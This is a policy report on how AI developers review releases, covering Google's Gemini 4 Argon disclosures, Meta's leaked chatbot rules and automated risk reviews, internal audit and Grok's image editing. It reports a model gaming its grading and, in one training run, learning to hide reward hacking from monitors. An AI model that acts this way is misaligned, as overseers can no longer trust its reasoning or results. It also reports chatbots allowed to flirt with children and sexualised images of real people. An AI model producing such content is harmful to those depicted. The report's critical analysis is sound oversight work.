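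The February 2025 version, which applied when 2.5 Pro came out, required a safety case for any model that reached a critical level, and a governance body had to find it adequate before general availability. The rule didn't affect 2.5 Pro, which was below every critical level. But it had the same weakness as Google's policy on technical reports, because a more dangerous model could have reached many people as an experimental release before the review was due. In September 2025 Google DeepMind described the reviews as coming before external launches, which is broader than general availability, and extended them to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

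Google also assesses what people will do with a model. For the first Gemini models, in 2023, it wrote impact assessments of their likely benefits and harms to society. Google said in its 2024 responsibility update that a published list of social harms, such as harms to particular groups of people, had informed its pre-launch risk assessments. Reviewers judge projects against the company's AI Principles. Until February 2025, these listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons. Google then dropped the list, so its process leaves more to reviewers' judgement than Microsoft's system of restricted uses does.

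The reviewers sit on several councils. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against the principles and advises the teams. The AGI Safety Council, led by the lab's co-founder Shane Legg, works with it on extreme risks from very powerful future systems, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The February 2025 framework named both councils, along with a Google-wide compliance council, as examples of bodies that could approve a response plan. It joined them with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them had to agree or what happened if they disagreed. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive makes the decision.

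In a progress report, Google (2025) counts more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety and $120 million for AI education and training. Neither these figures nor Microsoft's review totals show whether anyone has ever delayed a release.

### What Google disclosed about Argon

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of Argon's general release, explains how Google tested the model. The full results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long.

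Google disclosed that in one training run it had accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking apply to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by changing a test so that broken code passes. Models like Argon write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking and other bad behaviour.

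The penalty taught the model to mention its shortcuts less often. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, but words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end.

Google had some evidence that the penalty was the cause. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that the faulty run was small and "not part of any production model", so the percentages don't describe Argon. They support Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, and other developers can check their own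 training for the same mistake.

Dragan and Popa also report that Argon did not interfere with safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the research process as a whole.

Unlike the 2025 card, the Argon report covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with independent outside testing in all three areas of misuse. The manipulation assessment runs about 11 pages, longer than the weapons and hacking assessments combined. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. In the weapons section, Google also considers sandbagging, the possibility that the model did badly on purpose.

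Google tests its safeguards for coverage and robustness. Coverage tests check whether the filters catch the dangerous requests they are meant to, and robustness tests check whether the filters still work when someone tries to get around them. A filter could stop every plainly worded request for help with an attack but miss the same request inside a short story, and a single success rate would not show that difference.

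In a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time on Argon and 8.5% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 凤凰网 reported. Argon's rate was the lowest of any model in the test. At that rate, about 70 in 10,000 similar attempts would succeed, so a company connecting Argon to its email would still need permissions and approval steps.

The report is much better than six pages, but a small business that got access on 13 October was unlikely to read 90 pages before trying the model. It would need a short card it can rely on. The long report is mainly for specialists who can tell the business whether the card is fair.

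### Documents before or after a preview

The best argument for publishing a model card at first public access is that the developer should already have the information, since Google had to decide that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe enough for subscribers. If it had finished its tests by 25 March, it could have summarised them in a few pages that day. Unfinished tests would also make it hard to justify waiting for general availability, because the missing card would then be a sign that Google had launched too early.

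Google also has a good argument for a limited release. On 28 October it gave its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to Fairwind defenders, and said a broad release would follow once it had gathered feedback and worked on the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Safety testing is still "a critical but developing field", as Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) wrote in an account of Google DeepMind's own methods, and some faults appear only in real use, as happened with Bing's long conversations. A document finished before anyone outside has tried the model can't include such faults, and a strict deadline might encourage companies to publish documents with little detail or to withhold models for longer.

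But Google can learn from a preview without delaying publication of the evidence it already has. It could publish a short card when the public first gets access, listing the tests it has done, the main failures and the tests still to come, and then add what it learns from the preview. This wouldn't take much work, since Google already updates its cards.

The small group of vetted defenders could ask Google questions directly and knew they were handling a dangerous tool, so the public card for Carbon could reasonably wait while only they had the model. Google DeepMind's list still had no entry for it on 5 November. That reason for waiting no longer applied from 10 November, when Google opened Carbon to businesses, paying developers and subscribers on a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Argon's report is only a rough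 guide to the newer model. Franzen notes, for example, that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge.

Anonymous trials like the one on LMArena are harder to fit into a rule. People might vote differently if they knew which company had made a model, so a full card would spoil the comparison. The risk is also fairly low when users only compare answers. Google could have told users that the model was unreleased and its safety tests weren't finished, without naming it. It would also have been better not to use the name of a model that already had a card.

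## Meta's chatbot rules and automated risk reviews

Meta kept its rules for chatbots confidential, and the public learned about them in August 2025 after Reuters obtained a leaked copy. Several departments had approved the rules, which allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In May 2025, NPR had reported that Meta planned to automate most of the reviews meant to catch harmful features before launch.

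### What the chatbot rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and covered the Meta AI assistant and the other chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training these products, according to a Reuters report carried by Global News (*Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*).

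These rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child, take part in romantic role play and compliment a child's looks. One example involved an eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The rules on other subjects also mixed bans with exceptions. Chatbots could not use hate speech, but they could write a paragraph arguing that one race is less intelligent than another. They could also invent a story about a living person's health if they added that it was untrue. The section on celebrities was much more careful. It separately addressed three differently worded requests for sexual images of Taylor Swift and suggested a harmless alternative picture for one of them. The writers had clearly considered how people try to get around rules, so simple carelessness is unlikely to explain the section on children.

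Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. After Reuters sent questions in early August, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the new version of the document.

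Stone's explanation implies that Meta had two sets of rules that contradicted each other. A contractor who has a general policy against sexualising children and a detailed example marked "acceptable" will probably follow the example, because it applies more directly to the case they are judging.

The explanation also doesn't fit easily with the approvals. The reviewers may never have read the passages, which is possible in a document that long if each department checked only its own part. They may have read them and agreed, or someone may have added the examples after the approval. Hawley (2025), a US senator, wrote to Meta asking who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. He also demanded every draft and marked-up version by 19 September. Examining those would be the best way to find out which of these happened.

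Meta had also received a warning in May 2025, when 28 state attorneys general wrote to the company about reports that Meta AI was exposing children to sexually explicit material, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025). That letter should have prompted someone at Meta to reread the rules on children, but the passages were still in them more than two months later, when a reporter asked about them.

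Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called documents like this some of the best available evidence of how a chatbot is likely to behave, and wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions. OpenAI already publishes its equivalent, the Model Spec. Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that they're good, but if Meta had published its rules, outsiders would probably have spotted these passages within days. Staff who expected parents to read the passages might never have approved them.

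### Why an acceptable answer can still be harmful

Staff use a content standard to judge whether the model may give a particular answer, while an impact assessment starts with the people the product could affect.

Suppose a lonely 14-year-old spends an hour every night talking to a chatbot that plays a devoted partner. A contractor checks 500 of the chatbot's messages against the standard and correctly finds them all acceptable. But the teenager has stopped seeing friends and now believes the relationship is real. The contractor misses this harm because it comes from the whole relationship and the user's age, neither of which is visible in a single message.

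An impact assessment should catch this. The team would have to list teenagers as a group the product affects, consider emotional dependence as a possible harm and choose a mitigation, such as ending all romantic role play for under-18s. Microsoft's form asks for this kind of analysis. Meta may have done a similar assessment for its chatbots, but if so, the findings don't seem to have reached the people who wrote or approved the standards.

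The standards also set a minimum. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This is a sensible way to write rules for contractors, who need to know where the limit is. But a reviewer who approves minimum requirements hasn't decided that the product is good for a 14-year-old, and a busy executive could easily assume the reviewer has.

Meta's experience with social media may have contributed to the problem. When a user posts something unpleasant, the company decides whether it is bad enough to remove, and there are good reasons to leave up a lot of speech that nobody at Meta would defend. Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School, pointed out to Reuters that the situation is different when the company's own product creates the material. Many of the examples look as if someone had judged the chatbot's output by the standard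 for users' posts.

Senator Markey noticed another contradiction. Meta says children can't use its platforms, but it wrote examples involving them. Meta bars under-13s, so the example of an eight-year-old suggests that staff knew younger children might use the chatbots anyway. Markey again proposed keeping all minors away from the chatbots. This would be simpler to enforce than a rule about each type of conversation, but it would also stop a 16-year-old from getting help with homework.

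### The older reviews and the privacy settlement

For years, teams of reviewers at Meta checked before launch whether new features might violate users' privacy, harm minors, or spread false or toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that Meta could not send an update to billions of users until these reviewers had approved it. The reviewers therefore had the power to stop a release. Outsiders cannot say this with confidence about reviewers at most of the other companies.

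In 2012, Meta, then called Facebook, reached an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its handling of personal information. Current and former employees told NPR that this agreement made privacy reviews compulsory. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes a statement that the company has since spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme.

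The agreement concerned privacy, so it probably gave less protection to reviews of other harms. For example, a chatbot could flirt with a teenager while still handling the teenager's data as Meta promised.

### How the automated reviews were to work

In March 2025, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risk areas and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. According to internal documents that NPR obtained, Meta would automate up to 90% of risk assessments. The change was taking effect through April and May.

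People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those whose teams wanted more advice. But manual review was no longer the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. This exception might be due to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content.

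Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents only partly support this, because they show that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta may not have done so, and some decisions in these areas are minor, such as moving a button that parents use. But a company that calls a youth safety review "low-risk" needs a reliable way to tell which decisions are minor.

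Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that product teams could assess the risks of their own products. He said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its teams partly on how quickly they launch. He also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. A current employee who knew the review process called the change "fairly irresponsible".

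These are predictions, and people who work in risk review have a reason to defend it. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more positive. She thought AI could reduce duplicated work and said a company that wants both speed and quality will need AI, with people checking the results.

Harbath makes a good argument. If Meta made 1,000 changes a month and automated 900 of the reviews, the same number of reviewers could spend ten times as long on each of the other 100. But that depends on Meta keeping the reviewers, and the documents NPR describes emphasise faster launches rather than deeper reviews.

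Meta's other defence was that it audits the automated decisions. This helps only if the audits are large or well targeted. In the same invented example, suppose that the questionnaire missed a serious risk in 2% of the 900 automated cases, or 18. If auditors check a random 5% of the cases, or 45, they will find about one of the 18 on average. They would do better by concentrating on products that teenagers use, but then someone has to know in advance which products are likely to be risky.

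Microsoft also routes reviews by questionnaire, but the method can produce the wrong result even when teams answer honestly. Suppose a team at Meta had added a romantic chatbot in early 2025, and the questionnaire asked whether the feature could expose minors to unacceptable content. The team could have checked the standards, which allowed romantic conversation with a child, and honestly answered no. An instant decision based on that answer would have repeated the mistake in the standards. A human reviewer might have repeated it too, since several senior people had approved those standards, but would have had a chance to object. NPR's report doesn't connect the new process to the chatbot rules, so there is no evidence that automation caused the problem Reuters found.

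### Teenagers' access and the New Mexico case

In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, until it had built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. The leaked standards covered both, so the pause made better rules for the assistant more important.

The announcement came shortly before Meta went on trial in New Mexico. The state had sued in December 2023 for public nuisance and for violating its consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. According to the state's briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), it argued that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements had exposed children to harms including sexual exploitation. The state sued 20 months before the Reuters report, so the lawsuit can't have started as a case about the chatbot rules.

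A jury heard the consumer protection claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026, and a judge heard the nuisance claim in May, according to the New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that $420 million of this is for treatment.

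Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) lists chatbot measures among the safeguards in the judge's order, which will run for five years and include limits on teenagers' use and on adults' contact with minors. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, described the chatbot measure to Fortune as a direct ban on romantic and sexualised conversations with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). To comply, Meta would first have to find out which users are minors.

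The order may not change much soon. It applies only to children in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline, and the company has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### The multistate settlement

On 26 August, Meta settled a separate lawsuit by 51 attorneys general, who accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people. The settlement is worth up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). News reports often give the total as $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Texas therefore appears to account for about $1 billion.

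These sums are easily mistaken for penalties over AI chatbots. The table separates the two subjects.

| Outcome in 2026 | Amount | Main subject | Terms on AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury verdict, March | $375 million | Unfair practices by Meta | None; the verdict set penalties |
| New Mexico judgment, August | $567 million | Facebook and Instagram as a public nuisance | Restrictions, including the ban Torrez describes |
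| Multistate settlement, August | Up to $17 billion | Compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram | None among the main terms California lists |

Under the multistate settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta (2026) called this a new industry standard and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt it. Torrez welcomed the settlement as progress but regretted that it had no ban like New Mexico's on romantic chatbots. The settlement hardly regulates chatbots, so a teenager could spend part of the two hours on Instagram talking to one.

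More cases about chatbots seem likely. Torrez was already drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

Two executives signed the settlement for Meta, chief legal officer C.J. Mahoney and Protti, who had told staff about the automated reviews the year before, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The settlement gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information for five years and lets the auditor take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Outsiders had no such power over the chatbot rules. But the auditor's job is to check that Meta complies with the settlement,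 so the auditor may never look at the chatbot standards or at how Meta's automated system decides which features need a human reviewer.

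## Internal audit of the release process

In an internal audit, people who did not build the product check whether the company's release process works, then report to someone who can change it. They try to find weaknesses in the process, preferably before these lead to a bad release. Meta and OpenAI both had processes that failed to catch problems. Several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, and OpenAI ran its usual tests before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

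### The 2020 audit method

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed method for employees to audit an AI system against their company's own AI principles. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and several had helped to write the original proposal for model cards. They wanted the audit to happen during development because outside auditors tend to arrive after a system has already harmed someone. They describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think AI development needs slowing down in this way.

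The method has five stages. One of the paper's two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

In the scoping stage, auditors work out what the product is for and whom it could harm. The product team gives them its requirements document and confirms which principles apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. The booth looks fairly harmless at this point, because the worst likely result is an annoyed or excluded customer.

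During mapping, the auditors find out who built each part and interview them. This produces a map of the people involved, a record of the interviews and a first list of possible failures. For example, the booth could fail people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, or people whose culture has different norms about smiling.

In artifact collection, auditors use a checklist to gather the project's documents, including the model card and a datasheet describing the training data. They can make the team write any that are missing. The booth's datasheet shows that only about 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46.

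In the testing stage, auditors try to trigger the failures on their list. They record the results and rank each risk by likelihood and severity in a chart. The booth turns out to work worse for some under-represented groups, and it raises a privacy problem because it processes people's faces.

In the reflection stage, auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems. They put all the documents into a design history file and write a summary report. For the photo booth, the plan could include training on more varied faces, leaving the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on, and explaining how the company stores the pictures. The company could then approve the product.

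The other example is a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues accept that the company may have to cancel this project.

Both clients are fictional, so the paper explains how to carry out an audit but isn't evidence that one has ever stopped a bad release. It also leaves open how a company should choose which systems to audit and how good a result must be to pass, for example how close the booth's error rates for different groups must be. Without a standard for passing, the auditors could fully document a problem and the company could still release the product.

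### Scoring possible failures

The auditors' list of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. The team writes down each way the product could fail, what would happen and how to prevent it. In a common version, staff rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The table gives invented ratings for the landlord's repairs assistant, the made-up product used earlier to illustrate Microsoft's impact assessment.

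| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants who write little English wait longer for repairs | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |
| The assistant treats a gas leak as routine | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| Repair staff get the wrong job details | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |

The scores help the team decide what to test first. They also draw attention to problems that could go unnoticed for months, such as the longer wait for some tenants. But a gas leak that could kill a family gets the same score as a plumber arriving with the wrong part.

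This happens because the ratings only rank failures, but multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as about three times as bad as a severity of 3. The score also depends heavily on guesses. Lowering the likelihood of a missed gas leak from 2 to 1 would halve the score to 60, even though the team may not know whether it happens once in 1,000 chats or once in 10,000. A team in a hurry could easily lower its ratings until an awkward risk falls below the score that requires action.

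A simple precaution is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score. Raji and colleagues rate each risk high, mid or low instead of multiplying three scores, and they warn against treating measurements as ends in themselves. Some AI developers do use such formulas. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) note that NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but doesn't seem to connect the scores to specific scenarios.

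### Product teams, risk staff and auditors

Raji and colleagues have auditors examine one product at a time. In corporate governance, "internal audit" usually means a permanent team that reports to the board of directors and checks how the whole company manages risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) uses the term in this sense and relies on the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing responsibility for risk that most listed companies have adopted.

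Under this model, product teams are responsible for the risks of what they build. Risk staff, such as safety and compliance specialists, help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors tell the board whether both groups are doing their jobs well, but do neither job themselves. At Microsoft, for instance, the engineers behind Copilot Cowork would be responsible for its risks, and the Office of Responsible AI would do much of the challenging.

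The board needs internal audit as a separate source of information because most directors work part-time and get their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. For example, if a chief risk officer reported that a new model poses little risk, the head of internal audit would tell the board whether the method behind that conclusion was sound.

In early 2025, an auditor at OpenAI could have listed the behaviours that the company's Model Spec discourages and checked whether the release process tested for each one. This wouldn't have required deciding whether GPT-4o was too flattering. The process had no test for sycophancy, and the board could have learned this before the April launch.

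### The case for an audit function

According to Schuett, internal auditors could find weak practices, especially in the tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers may leave out an important test, or run one in a laboratory that is a poor guide to real use. The people who test a model during training are often the people building it, so they have a reason to play down bad results. Auditors could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows its safety framework properly or only superficially.

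An internal audit team would also keep the board better informed. Schuett uses OpenAI's 2023 crisis as an example, because some directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. He adds that nobody can say what an audit team would have changed.

Finally, whistleblowers could go to the auditors. Auditors don't report to management, so engineers might trust them more than they would trust a manager. They also work for the company, so confidentiality is less of a problem than when staff talk to outsiders. This would be useful at a company like OpenAI, where one of the three researchers fired in 2026 said the company had objected to how he communicated with an outside evaluator.

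Schuett concedes that audits can slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the launch by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could be in a developer's own interest. After Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value.

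His other two concessions seem more serious. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence nominally independent auditors. The benefits also depend on skilled auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. A weak team could do harm by assuring the board that a poor process works.

Studies of other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The findings also may not apply to AI, because fraud auditors can compare a company's accounts with established standards, whereas AI developers still disagree about what makes a good safety test.

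### Choices in setting one up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines practical options for what auditors could review. They could review the model itself, for instance by checking whether a test of its ability to help with biological weapons measures that ability accurately. They could also review the systems around the model, such as access controls and logging, or the company's governance, including whether the right people approved a release and had the right information.

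Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are the most expensive, go out of date fastest and are most likely to delay a launch. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they can miss practical failures. For example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known security flaws unpatched.

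The evidence auditors are allowed to see limits what they can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and detailed procedures show how it plans to do it. Interviews and incident records show what staff do. Logs, test results and sometimes the model's weights show whether the technology works. Auditors who see only the policies and procedures can judge the design of a safeguard but not whether it works in practice.

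In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but eleven months is a long time for a safeguard to have a gap. An auditor who read only the company's policies would probably have missed it too, but would have had a much better chance of finding it by regularly comparing the policies with records from the running system.

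Giving auditors access to technical information is also risky, because a leak of model weights could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and monitoring of what auditors open. OpenAI has already done something similar: it gave Apollo Research, an outside testing group, limited access to the internal reasoning of two models to check for scheming.

A company can staff its internal audits with its own employees, an outside firm or both. Its own auditors know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. Auditors who used to work on safety also need to wait before auditing anything they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly, but it knows less about the company and has to handle more of its confidential information. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists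 when needed. This seems sensible, particularly since few candidates have all the necessary skills. A company can also change its approach over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its audits in 2018 and had mostly its own auditors by 2024.

Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. That is too slow for some parts of frontier AI, where major models come out about every 110 days, so about three could be released between annual audits. But more frequent audits would take safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, extra audits after incidents or unexpected jumps in model ability, and automated checks for systems such as logging. An urgent review of one problem could take six to eight weeks.

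### What developers have now

Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function for these risks. A little more evidence has appeared since then. Microsoft says its Frontier Governance Framework is subject to "independent internal audit", but it's unclear whether the auditors examine the AI risks themselves or only check that staff follow the procedures. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, promises both internal audits and annual external audits of whether it follows its policy.

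Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and an outside review about once a year. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the outside review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk assessment on time without judging whether the assessment was correct.

In 2024 Anthropic reported, after checking itself, that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. An independent reviewer should probably have had a say in whether to extend the interval after a missed deadline, even if Anthropic was right about rushed work. Anthropic's public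 log of changes to the policy, last updated in May 2026, includes no result from an outside compliance review.

Anthropic has separate rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and must be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They get almost the full report and can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), these are good rules, but Anthropic has to use them only in narrow circumstances, and the Trust hadn't asked for a review of the August 2026 report.

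At OpenAI, outside critics have done some of an auditor's work. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler argued with the company over when its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous", but the critics thought it was clear. The company said the safeguards applied only if a model could also act by itself for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to test. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a release. An internal auditor could at least have asked OpenAI to settle the meaning in advance. The company's brief announcement of its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 mentions outside expert input but not internal audit.

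### How the written frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others reviewed them for consistency. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

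The median for risk governance was 20%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The table shows the results for G42 and the six companies this report covers.

| Company | Risk governance overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
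| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% |

A company that matched the best governance promise made by any of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 75%. Most of them could therefore improve a lot by adopting promises that a competitor has already made.

These scores measure written promises, though, not what companies do. Google DeepMind has review councils and could be better governed than its 12% suggests, while a company with an excellent document might ignore it. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which got the highest mark for external audit. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

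Some of the scores are out of date because the study used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. But the general finding still seems to hold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority over decisions.

### Internal and external audits

Internal auditors usually have better access than outside auditors. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that outside auditors could see only a model's outputs, while employees could examine the training data and earlier versions. Developers have since shown some outsiders much more, but they still decide how much to show.

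External auditors are usually more independent than internal ones because the developer can't promote them or move them to another team. But it can decline to hire them again, and a firm that also sells consulting to the developer has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's rules for Risk Report reviewers partly address this by excluding groups that depend entirely on income from AI developers.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that staff may also tell an outsider things they haven't told senior managers. The same openness creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One. A developer can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers and recording which files they read,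 but that adds to the cost.

An internal audit report normally goes to the board, and the public may never hear about it. External reviews can be just as secret. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a company only announces that a review took place. In the most demanding, it publishes a summary and gives the details privately to people such as regulators. Customers would learn almost nothing from the announcement, and might wrongly assume that the company had passed the review.

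Whoever conducts it, a review can check whether staff followed the release process or whether the process is good enough. Homewood and colleagues call the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o might well have passed a compliance review but not an adequacy review. Anthropic's annual outside review covers only compliance, so its own staff and board still have to do most of the harder work of judging adequacy.

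## Grok's image editing and the laws on risk assessment

Companies can mostly decide whether anyone audits their release process, but EU and UK law requires large social networks to assess the risks of an important new feature before they launch it. In January 2026, regulators in both places began investigating whether X had done this for image editing by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At the time xAI also owned X, so the same group developed the model and deployed the product.

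### How the images spread

Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. The image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* (2026). Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs.

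Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reporting for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

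The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk has sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying those proportions to about 4.6 million images gives roughly 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 sexualised images of likely children.

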